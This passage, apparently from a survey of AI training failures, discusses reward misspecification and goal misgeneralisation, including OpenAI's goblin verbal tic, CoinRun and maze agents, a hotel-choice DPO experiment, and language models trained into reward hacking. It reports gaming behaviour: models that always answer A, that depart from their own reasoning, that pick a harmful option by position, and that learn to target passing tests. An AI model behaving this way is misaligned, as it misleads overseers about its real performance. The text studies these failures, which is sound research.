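Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, worked with full conversations. They used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic with 160,800 pairs, in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful response. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each response for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the dataset was meant to teach. The other 17 included eloquence and positive sentiment. The researchers then fitted the equation

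score = prompt effect + Σ βₖ × (1 if the response has feature k, otherwise 0) + error.

The prompt effect accounts for whatever the two responses in a pair share. Each βₖ estimates how many points a response gains from feature k when its other labels stay the same. Revel and colleagues fitted the equation to two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, one from before training on Anthropic's pairs and one from after.

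The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, as the training intended. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so in this case training on human comparisons reduced an existing bonus for style but didn't remove it. If the 0.81 points are a real effect of eloquence, then by the tilting formula with β = 0.5, the best policy trained on this score would multiply the odds of an eloquent response over an equally good plain one by about five.

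The regression can't establish that eloquence itself raises the score. The helpfulness label is only yes or no, so eloquence may partly reflect how helpful a response is. Revel and colleagues therefore also had a small language model, Mistral 7B, rewrite a random 1 per cent of the pairs in a different tone with the same meaning. They focused on responses whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same after rewriting.

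Before the rewriting, the trained reward model had ranked 74 per cent of all pairs as people had. On the rewritten pairs it managed 71 per cent. Only changes in sentiment had a statistically significant connection with new errors. If the rewrite made the preferred response less positive, the odds that a correctly ranked pair became misranked rose by a factor of 1.13. If it made the rejected response more positive, they rose by a factor of 1.12. (The paper's sentence on the 1.12 says "chosen" where its notation refers to the rejected response.)

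These effects are small. If 10 per cent of pairs would have become misranked anyway, a factor of 1.13 raises that to 11.2 per cent. A bonus for positive wording would produce effects in this direction, but most errors must have other causes.

The reward model disagreed with the human raters on 26 per cent of the original pairs, and the raters may have been wrong about some of them. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on 86 per cent of the pairs where the reward model agreed with them both before and after training, but on only 34 per cent of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with them both times. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73 per cent of all pairs, so many of the choices were probably close.

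### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

These studies measured scores but did not examine their effect on a trained policy. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define a verbal tic as a recurring expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need". They consider preference training a plausible cause of the words that language models overuse in scientific abstracts, but regard the mechanism as unsettled. OpenAI could examine its own rewards, and in *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) it connected one of them with the habits of a model that millions of people used.

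ChatGPT let users choose a personality for the model. One personality, "Nerdy", added instructions to the start of each conversation telling the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor who doesn't take itself too seriously. In training, OpenAI used a reward designed to encourage this style.

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

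Mentions of "goblin" rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. Responses in the Nerdy style made up 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. A fashion for goblins on the internet would have affected the styles more evenly.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were or how many datasets there were, although 76.2 per cent is impossible with fewer than 21. If creature words had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, the outputs with those words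 would score higher in 16 or more of 21 datasets by chance about 1.3 per cent of the time.

OpenAI concludes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures". The audit supports this but doesn't show whether the word itself raised the reward. Outputs that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI would have needed pairs like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, with the goblin replaced by an equally playful metaphor, to separate the effect of the word from that of playfulness. The distinction makes little difference to the policy, because goblins become more common in its outputs either way.

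### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but OpenAI found that mentions also rose during training in outputs without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate tripled from 3 in 100 outputs to 9 in 100 with the instructions, it might have tripled from 3 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000 without them.

The tilting formula doesn't predict this. It treats each prompt separately, so the best policy would use more creature words only where they raise the reward. But a real network uses the same weights for every prompt. An update that makes "goblin" more likely after one set of instructions can make it more likely everywhere, unless training also teaches the network to tell the situations apart. If training had multiplied the odds of a rare word by the same factor in both conditions, we would expect an equal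 proportional rise.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed up on the goblin case by testing whether the habit would spread from one system prompt to others in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned copies of each model on answers that always contained the word "goblin", using a different system prompt for each copy, and then tested the copies under other prompts. Copies trained under "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned goblins under many other prompts. For copies trained under some of the more distinctive prompts, the habit was mostly limited to the training prompt.

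The researchers also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default state before fine-tuning. They did this for goblins and three other habits, with 15 prompts each. The further a prompt moved the activations, the larger the gap tended to be between the habit's rate under that prompt and its average rate under the others. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

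In one set of runs with a prompt labelled "Playful", the gap for goblins was about 62 percentage points, meaning that much of the habit depended on the prompt. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, in which mentions outside the Nerdy style grew by a similar proportion but remained far rarer. An important difference is that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on examples that all contained the word, while OpenAI's model learned to use it from a reward.

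According to OpenAI, the habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning. Developers reuse a model's outputs as training examples, and some of those outputs contained creature words. The next model learned from them, used the words more often and could supply further examples. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many entries with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

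A model trained on a random sample of its own outputs should on average use each word about as often as before. A word becomes more common if developers keep the outputs that score well and the word appears more often in those. If "goblin" appears in 1 per cent of outputs, and developers are 1.5 times as likely to keep an output with the word as one without, it would appear in about 1.5 per cent after one round and nearly 5 per cent after four. If the developers also drop the Nerdy instructions when they store the examples, the model learns to use the word in ordinary conversations. OpenAI doesn't report how it selected or stored the examples.

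### The remedies and GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creature words in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Retiring the personality explains most of that drop, even without any change to the model. If two-thirds of all mentions came from Nerdy responses, and those users then received responses in other styles, mentions should fall by about two-thirds. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data that contained creature words.

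These training changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did outside that style. This fits the idea that the habit had passed into the fine-tuning data, although GPT-5.5 will have differed from GPT-5.4 in other ways too.

When OpenAI's employees tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, they noticed the goblins immediately. The company added an instruction telling the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless clearly relevant. Such a prompt may hide the habit, but it doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the goblins back. It hasn't published figures on how well the instruction worked, or on whether a later model trained with the corrected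 reward and data lost the habit.

### What kind of failure it was

The evidence for the cause comes only from OpenAI. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* quotes users who noticed that GPT-5.5 kept calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins". Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reproduces a post, dated the day before OpenAI's explanation, about the Codex instruction. These reports independently confirm the habit and the instruction, but not the cause. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* names OpenAI as its only source.

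Outsiders can't repeat the audit because the reward, the outputs and the datasets are not public. OpenAI also doesn't report the most direct test, training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward. It counted words but didn't measure how many of the mentions were out of place, and Wu and colleagues point out that frequency alone doesn't show that an expression is inappropriate.

If the account is right, the reward was misspecified. OpenAI wanted a playful style, but the reward gave extra points to outputs with creature metaphors, however often the model had already used them. The account doesn't specify whether the reward came from a model trained on comparisons or from written criteria, so nobody outside the company can tell how it came to favour these metaphors.

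The habit's spread to other styles looks more like goal misgeneralisation, since the Nerdy reward didn't apply there. But it doesn't meet the strict definition, because the feedback had rewarded the habit where the model learned it.

A higher probability for a few words is enough to explain everything OpenAI measured, so the case doesn't show that the model pursues goblins as a goal either. We would expect a model with that goal to do more, such as steer conversations towards folklore or find substitutes when a user forbids the word. The closest evidence of a goal is a single anecdote, which is very weak evidence. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters, the crude result looked more like a goblin.

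The title of a forum post, *the goblins are the paperclips*, alludes to a thought experiment about a machine that sacrifices everything else to make paperclips. The post treats the case as specification gaming and argues, more modestly, that people noticed the problem because the proxy was a single noun that anyone could search for, and that most such errors will be harder to find. No list of words would have revealed the preference for vague answers, for example, and Bharadwaj and colleagues needed pairs of rewritten answers and expert judges to measure it.

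## Policies that pursue the proxy although the feedback was right

OpenAI could trace part of its goblin problem to a faulty reward. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the training scores are correct, so rechecking them won't reveal a fault. Outsiders rarely see a company's training scores, so most of the clear evidence comes from small experiments in which researchers set the rewards themselves and knew they were right.

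### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation for reinforcement learning agents. In the new environment, the agent must earn a low reward, and a goal must explain its behaviour better than a fixed rule does. To compare the two explanations, they sort policies into agents, which act to maximise some reward R, and devices, which follow a rule d for what to do in each situation. If τ is a record of what the policy did, then

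p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible rewards, and

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible rules.

Here η is a prior, the weight each reward or rule has before anyone sees the behaviour. A policy counts as goal-directed if p_agent is larger than p_device on average over its behaviour in the new environment.

Langosco and colleagues compared the agent and device explanations on paths through a small grid. One policy had learned to reach a goal square and kept going to the same place after the goal had moved. Its path was about eight million times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. Another policy had memorised its route and got stuck when it started from a different square. The researchers calculated only a 7 per cent chance that this policy was an agent.

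*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that the definition doesn't formally specify what counts as a low reward. An expert might give the false kettle review 2 out of 10. Whether that score is low depends on what it is compared with, such as an honest review or random text.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by performance, without using rewards or priors. A model is capable of a task if a better prompt or a little fine-tuning quickly gets it to do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without such help. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. For their examples, they also require a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task, which excludes models that are merely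 erratic.

Shah and colleagues' definition covers any learning system and is stricter about capability than Langosco and colleagues'. Suppose the test notes for the leaking kettle are in a table format that the assistant can't read, and it writes praise. This could meet Langosco and colleagues' definition, but Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability. A developer could check whether the assistant can read the notes by asking it to list the faults before writing. If it lists the leak and the switch correctly, it can read the notes, and something else must explain its usual praise.

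### Does a word count meet the conditions?

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions that fail when anything changes. Some proxy must also correlate with the intended objective in training, but correlate much less, or negatively, in the new environment.

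A count of positive words easily meets both conditions. A language model is trained on a huge range of text, so it will write fluently about almost any product. The count correlates with quality in reviews of decent kettles but not when the kettle leaks. But the conditions are weak, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge, because nearly every realistic task meets them, so meeting them shows only that a policy could learn the count.

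Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies partly because a proxy, such as positive wording, can be simple. A proxy may also be denser than the intended objective, meaning the agent has more frequent opportunities to achieve it. They compare this with evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced humans who care more about food and love.

The argument from density is weaker for a word count, and simplicity is the better reason to expect a policy to learn it. The count is denser than accuracy because every word adds to it, while accuracy depends on the whole review. But a policy that receives one mark at the end of each review gets no extra feedback for individual words, so density gives the count no obvious advantage in training.

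### Coins, mazes and a needless question

The original experiments used arcade-style games from the Procgen collection, which generates new levels automatically. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

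Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced this failure, because reaching the coin in those levels was no longer the same as running to the end. Varying the layout of the levels had not been enough.

A maze experiment suggests that a few exceptions won't always be enough to stop an agent from learning a proxy. An agent trained with cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training, and enlarged the region in steps. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. When the cheese is near the corner, its position still fits "go to the top right" fairly well, whereas a randomly placed coin in CoinRun often contradicts "run to the end".

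In a second maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random location. At test time, the maze contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked its way to the gem. It is debatable whether this was a mistake, because the rewards never indicated whether colour or shape mattered, and the choice was wrong only if the designer wanted lines.

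Another game gave points only for opening locked chests, each of which required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them. It sometimes even tried to reach the on-screen display of keys it had already collected. Keys are more common than open chests, and in training they had always been useful for opening chests.

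A researcher who sees an agent follow a proxy may misidentify the proxy. The CoinRun agents could have been heading for the right-hand side or for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. But the training algorithm also uses a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and its predictions were highest just before the wall. So one correct reward produced different proxies in two parts of the same system. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict such outcomes from an agent's training history. It trains agents in several stages, offers them a choice between two objects, and models their preferences with a few hidden variables that change during training.

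Shah and colleagues added cases from other kinds of system, including a game in which an agent collects apples while monsters chase it and shields protect it. They trained the agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After it had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Yet in training it had earned points for apples and never for shields, so it had the information needed to tell the two goals apart. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved as intended.

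The clearest text example in "Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" uses Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten worked dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking the user for the unknown values. Every expression in the examples had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when evaluating 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer, although the prompt had told it to give the value once all the variables were known. The ten examples were consistent both with asking only for needed values and with always asking at least one question, and Gopher's behaviour fits the second rule.

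No reward was involved and Gopher's weights didn't change, so the ten examples took the place of training. This makes the case a useful precedent for wording, because a habit in the text appeared where it served no purpose. But Shah and colleagues designed most of their cases to produce misgeneralisation, and they acknowledge that such cases provide little information about how often it happens in practice.

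### Choosing hotels by their street numbers

Moya and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the kettle reviews. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to recommend one of two hotels to a traveller. Each hotel had a hidden true value, which depended on its price, star rating and distance from the traveller's destination, and on whether it had the amenities the traveller needed. The hotel with the higher true value always won the comparison.

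The descriptions also gave seven attributes that had no effect on the true value: street number, floor number, the age of the building, the year of its last renovation, the tier of the hotel chain, the size of the lobby and the number of employees. In the training data, the researchers set these attributes according to the true value, with a correlation strength of 0.99. Better hotels therefore had newer buildings and larger lobbies, and even their street numbers correlated with quality. The model could choose well by weighing price against distance, or by looking at almost any of the irrelevant attributes.

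The researchers trained the model with DPO on 5,000 pairs and tested it on three sets of 2,000. One set kept the correlation, one removed it and one reversed it, so that the best hotels had the attributes previously found in the worst. They also trained versions in which 30 per cent of the training data were ties, which are pairs of almost equally good hotels with the winner chosen at random.

| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
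|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties whose irrelevant attributes differed as much as possible | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| With ties whose irrelevant attributes still followed true value | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |

The model trained on ordinary pairs lost 28 percentage points of accuracy when the correlation reversed, although every label it had learned from was correct. Testing on more hotels of the same kind would not have revealed this, because the first two models are nearly equally accurate while the correlation holds. Adding ties increased the amount of data as well as changing its composition, but both kinds of tie added the same number of pairs, so the amount of data can't explain the gap of almost 10 points between them in the reversed test. In a separate set of runs, making ties 10 per cent of the data raised accuracy in that test by 11.4 points.

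A rough calculation shows how much the model may have relied on the irrelevant attributes. Let D be the difference in true value between two hotels, and suppose that the model's score for the pair is

(D + e) + r × S,

where e is the error in its reading of the relevant facts, S is the difference in the irrelevant attributes, and r is their weight relative to the facts. S is about equal to D in training and to −D in the reversed test. If D and e are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations 1 and s, the chance of choosing the better hotel is

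½ + arctan((1 + r)/s)/π with the correlation kept, and

½ + arctan((1 − r)/s)/π with it reversed.

The accuracies in the table then give r = 0.79 for ordinary pairs and r = 0.29 for the most effective ties. So the model trained on ordinary pairs gave the irrelevant attributes about four-fifths as much weight as the facts. If S varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 once the correlation is gone, the calculation predicts accuracies of 77 and 87 per cent for these two models. The measured values were 74 and 83 per cent, so the weights are approximate.

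This experiment is the closest to the word-count case with correct labels. The model's input is ordinary prose, the misleading cues are surface details of that prose, and a formula gives the true values, so there is no doubt about what the feedback rewarded. In the kettle example, someone could suspect that the expert favoured cheerful reviews.

The analogy has limits. The model only chose between descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would have filled its own text with the cues. A correlation of 0.99 is also probably much stronger than the one between positive wording and quality in real reviews. Some of the irrelevant attributes often matter to travellers, so a language model may have learned before DPO that recently renovated hotels are better, and the results don't include its accuracy before training. The street numbers don't have this problem, but the experiment didn't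 vary them separately.

Moya and colleagues call the result "policy misgeneralization", which is a good term because the behaviour doesn't meet Shah and colleagues' requirement for goal misgeneralisation, a near-optimal score on some other task. If the model had simply followed the irrelevant attributes, it would have chosen the worse hotel in nearly every reversed pair, but it did so in about 36 per cent of them. Its behaviour still fits the intended goal better than it fits the proxy.

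### Models that always choose A

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* reports a much purer case. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train several families of language models on 1,266 mathematics problems turned into multiple-choice questions. The reward depended on the response's format and whether its final letter was correct. One set of models trained on questions with the correct answer in a random position, and the other on questions where it was always A. The researchers then tested both sets on 135 new questions with the answer positions shuffled.

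After training with shuffled answer positions, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 67 per cent of the test questions right and chose A 33 per cent of the time. After training with the correct answer always under A, it chose A 99 per cent of the time, and its accuracy fell to 26 per cent, about chance. Larger models from the same family mostly continued to solve the problems. The ambiguous reward therefore allowed the shortcut but didn't make it inevitable, though size alone didn't determine which models were susceptible.

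The models also had to write out their reasoning, which gives some evidence of whether they could still do the mathematics. In 29 per cent of the test questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B's reasoning ended with the right number but its final choice was wrong, usually A. After training on shuffled answers, this rate was close to zero. When a language model graded the reasoning, the two rates were 43 and 11 per cent. For the 3-billion-parameter model trained with the answer under A, the two methods gave results further apart, at 19 and 66 per cent, so the true rate is uncertain. By either method, though, many of the wrong choices came from a model that had worked out the right answer, which is the kind of retained capability that Shah and colleagues' definition requires.

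The habit also spread to questions outside mathematics. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 50 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, on subjects such as biology and management. It chose A for 72 to 80 per cent of them, depending on the training run, compared with 24 to 32 per cent for the versions trained on shuffled answers. They then gave the model a choice between doing something harmful and doing honest work. It chose the harmful option in 84 per cent of 50 samples when that option was under A, and never when the same text was under B.

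Swapping the options shows that the model was following their position and that their content made little difference. Without that comparison, the first result might look like a change in the model's values. However, this is a single prompt, and the effect was largest in the most susceptible model.

Another 200 steps of training on shuffled answers restored some models but not others. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A for about 84 per cent of the MMLU questions. Correcting the data for one task therefore doesn't guarantee that a habit disappears in others. OpenAI's goblins spread in a similar way, but from a faulty reward.

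### Feedback that is correct only about the outcome

Correct feedback can still leave out much of what the model does. In the multiple-choice experiment, the researchers rewarded the right letter and did not check whether it followed from the reasoning. Feedback like that is correct about every answer, but it does not reward a model for keeping its answer consistent with its reasoning.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, an online post by Azarbal and collaborators, reports that training on perfectly labelled outcomes increased a model's tendency to hack rewards, even when the test tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. The researchers used a form of context distillation, training the model on responses written under a different prompt. They later analysed the reasoning in those responses and found that 50 per cent mentioned a test case, 32 per cent stated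 an intention to pass the tests and 20 per cent identified one of the test cases as incorrect.

The reasoning may explain part of the effect. If a response contains reasoning about passing tests and reaches a good result, training on it reinforces both. Similarly, an expert might rightly give full marks to an accurate review whose draft began with a plan to sound enthusiastic, and training would then make both accuracy and such plans more likely. But half the responses didn't mention test cases, and the figures don't show how much the other half contributed to the effect.

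This case is hard to fit into the usual definitions. Goal misgeneralisation normally requires a new situation in which the proxy and the intended goal diverge, but here the tasks were of the same kind as in training. The prompts used to generate the responses did differ from those used when training on them, which could count as the new situation. The feedback could also be considered incomplete, because it covered the result but not how the model reached it.

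Another problem remains even if the feedback covers everything the labeller can see. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an AI trained to say whether computer code is correct, with labels that are always right. The AI may learn to predict whether the code is correct or what label the human engineer would give. Both rules are optimal in training, and they differ only on code that would fool the engineer. Similarly, a review assistant that writes what is accurate and one that writes what the expert will judge to be accurate get the same marks as long as the expert makes no mistakes.

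### Is a wording habit a goal?

In ordinary language, someone who has a goal looks for ways to reach it. It seems odd to say this of a model that uses too many warm adjectives. Some researchers would call the adjectives a shortcut, meaning a surface feature that the model relies on because that feature predicted the reward. The question is whether competent behaviour that fits a goal is enough to say the model has one.

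Shah and colleagues think an agent's behaviour is enough to identify goal misgeneralisation for their purposes. They want to identify failures in which a model remains capable but pursues the wrong goal, since these can do more harm than random failures. One of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The harm is the same whether or not the agent had an internal representation of a goal.

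The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term even more broadly, describing goal misgeneralisation as an AI model drawing "incorrect general lessons from its training data", with the coin experiment as its example. Read literally, this definition would include the hotel model and almost any bad behaviour that a model learns from sound data.

Judging goals from behaviour is difficult mainly because some goal fits any behaviour. Every policy is optimal for its own implied reward, the quantity that DPO relies on. For example, a model that misplaces a comma is optimal under a reward for putting commas there. Langosco and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices avoids this problem only if the prior gives very little weight to such contrived rewards. They acknowledge that a useful prior is hard to define and that the calculation becomes intractable outside small environments.

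Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that looking inside the model doesn't make the measurement objective, because researchers still have to decide which internal states count as goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes their objections to behavioural methods seriously, noting the problems posed by coarse goals, uncertainty and settings with several agents. It responds by probing the models for internal representations relevant to the goal.

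It may be more useful to measure how strongly a model pursues a proxy than to ask whether it does. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the capabilities it has to achieve a goal, and finds that most of the models it tested are not fully goal-directed. By this standard, a model pursues positive wording only weakly if it could easily write far more positive text than it does. The small models trained on VADER's word values stayed far below the maximum even when they were rewarded for nothing else, though limited training may explain this as much as any lack of willingness.

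The cases in this section differ in how closely the model followed the proxy and how clearly it kept the relevant skill.

| Case | Proxy | How closely behaviour followed it in the test | Evidence of retained skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Run to the right | Generally | Avoided obstacles and enemies |
| Maze with a gem | Go to the yellow object | 89% of trials | Found its way through new mazes |
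| Gopher | Ask at least one question | Asked about known numbers when there were no unknowns | Correct with one or three unknowns |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Choose A | 99% of answers | Reasoning often reached the right number |
| Hotel model, ordinary pairs | Follow the irrelevant attributes | About 36% of reversed pairs | Chose the better hotel in the other 64% |

The maze agent is the strongest case for a learned goal. It reached the gem through mazes it had never seen, so no single sequence of movements can describe what it learned. Always choosing A fits Shah and colleagues' definition almost perfectly, but it is also about as simple as a fixed rule can be. It is classified differently under the two definitions because describing the policy as a device explains its behaviour at least as well as describing it as an agent.

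The kettle assistant could be like either of them. If it only adds adjectives, a fixed rule about words is enough to explain the reviews. If it also leaves out the leak, dwells on the sturdy lid and presents the faulty switch as a safety feature, it is making the review favourable in several ways, and "make the product sound good" becomes the simpler explanation. Banning a list of adjectives would solve most of the problem in the first case, but in the second the developer should expect the assistant to praise the kettle in other words.

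Whether the assistant has a goal or a habit matters much less for repairing the training data, because in either case the expert's marks were right and the reviews in training did not separate praise from accuracy.

### What the labellers would have preferred

In practice, establishing that the feedback was correct is often harder than deciding whether the model has a goal. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training had included few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" had nearly always been a good rule.

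But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness during training, so the labellers might have preferred the detailed advice to a refusal. If they did, the feedback was wrong and the example is not goal misgeneralisation. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the labels for such questions were noisy, with some labellers preferring the harmful answer and others not. Shah and colleagues therefore leave open whether the example is goal misgeneralisation.

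The test their discussion suggests is to ask how the labellers would have scored the alternative output, which for InstructGPT is a polite refusal. The model misgeneralised from sound feedback only if the labellers would have preferred the refusal.

Feedback can favour one answer even when the labellers are split. Suppose 60 per cent of them prefer the detailed answer to the refusal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the detailed answer's reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the detailed answer over the refusal by exp(4.05), or about 58. So if the training data included such questions, a modest majority could have produced the behaviour by itself, and it would be mostly a specification failure.

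The hotel and multiple-choice experiments easily pass the test, because a formula or an answer key decided every comparison, so we can calculate what the feedback would have been for any alternative. OpenAI's Nerdy style probably fails it, because the reward tended to favour the version with the goblin.

For the kettle assistant, the developer should ask the same expert, with the same instructions as in training, to compare the false review with an honest one. If the company has since told its experts to be stricter about accuracy, an expert following the new instructions would judge by a different standard, and a model that had learned exactly what was rewarded in training would look as if it had misgeneralised.

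## Tests that show whether a model tracks quality or wording

Asking how the expert would have marked a false review shows whether the feedback was right. But neither that check nor a high score on more reviews of the same kind shows what the model learned from the feedback.

Suppose a developer tests a reward model on 1,000 new pairs of kettle reviews. In 980 pairs the better review also has more positive words, and in the other 20 it has fewer. A model that judges quality perfectly would score 100 per cent, and a model that only counts positive words would score 98 per cent. Real models also make ordinary mistakes, so few developers would see a score of 98 per cent as a sign of a fault.

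Without those 20 pairs, the test would give no information at all. By Bayes' rule,

odds of "quality" over "words" after the test = odds before × P(outputs | quality) / P(outputs | words).

If both rules predict the same outputs, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change, however many reviews the developer adds. A useful test therefore needs texts on which the rules disagree.

### Four versions of one review

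The basic test crosses content with wording. For a kettle with a sturdy lid, a leak and a faulty switch, the developer could write these four reviews:

| | Few positive words | Many positive words |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | "The round, grey lid fits normally. The kettle leaks and the switch is faulty." | "The excellent, sturdy lid fits beautifully. The kettle leaks and the switch is faulty." |
| False | "The round, grey lid fits normally. The kettle holds water and the switch works." | "The excellent, sturdy lid fits beautifully. The kettle holds water and the switch works." |

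The next table gives invented scores out of 10 for four reward models. The effect of content is the average score of the two accurate reviews minus the average of the two false ones. The effect of wording is the average score of the reviews with many positive words minus the average of those with few.

| Invented model | Accurate, few | Accurate, many | False, few | False, many | Effect of content | Effect of wording |
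|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows quality | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Follows positive words | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Mixes the two | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gives credit for praise only in false reviews | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

All four models give 8 to the accurate, warm review and 2 to the false, flat one. Ordinary data consist mostly of these two combinations, so the models would look identical on such data. Their scores differ in the other two columns, which show the accurate, flat review and the false, warm one.

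The last two models have the same main effects but different faults. Positive words add 2 points to any review under the mixed model. They add 4 points to a false review and nothing to an accurate one under the last model, which is probably worse for buyers. A developer should therefore look at all four averages as well as the two main effects.

Testing one kettle isn't enough, because a model may react oddly to a particular sentence. If the effect of wording varies between products with a standard deviation of 3 points, 100 sets of four reviews estimate the average effect with a standard error of 0.3 points. Reward scores have no natural unit, so the effect of wording is most informative as a ratio to the effect of content. For the mixed model, this ratio is one half. The reversed hotel test gives a quick accuracy figure, but it can't separate the two effects because it used only cases where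 the facts and the irrelevant attributes disagreed.

A policy writes reviews rather than scoring them, but it also assigns each text a probability. The developer can therefore score a text with log(π/π0), the log ratio in DPO's implied reward, which measures what training changed. If wording affects the training reward, the reward is at fault, but if it affects only the policy's score, the policy has probably misgeneralised. The developer should still have the policy write reviews from test notes, since it may rarely produce anything like the four prepared texts.

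### Changing the wording and nothing else

Adding a positive word to a review usually adds a claim. Calling the leaking kettle excellent would make the accurate review less accurate, so a model that tracks quality should lower its score. The four reviews avoid this by praising only the lid, which really is sturdy. The flat versions describe the lid as "round" and "grey" so that all versions of a sentence have the same length. Otherwise, a preference for long reviews could be mistaken for a preference for praise. Readers who know the test notes should also compare the two wordings. If they find one more useful than the other, the rewrite has changed the quality too.

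A test with hundreds of products usually needs a language model to do the rewriting. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote both versions in their reward-model pairs. This cancels many of the side effects that rewriting has on style, but not the changes it makes to content.

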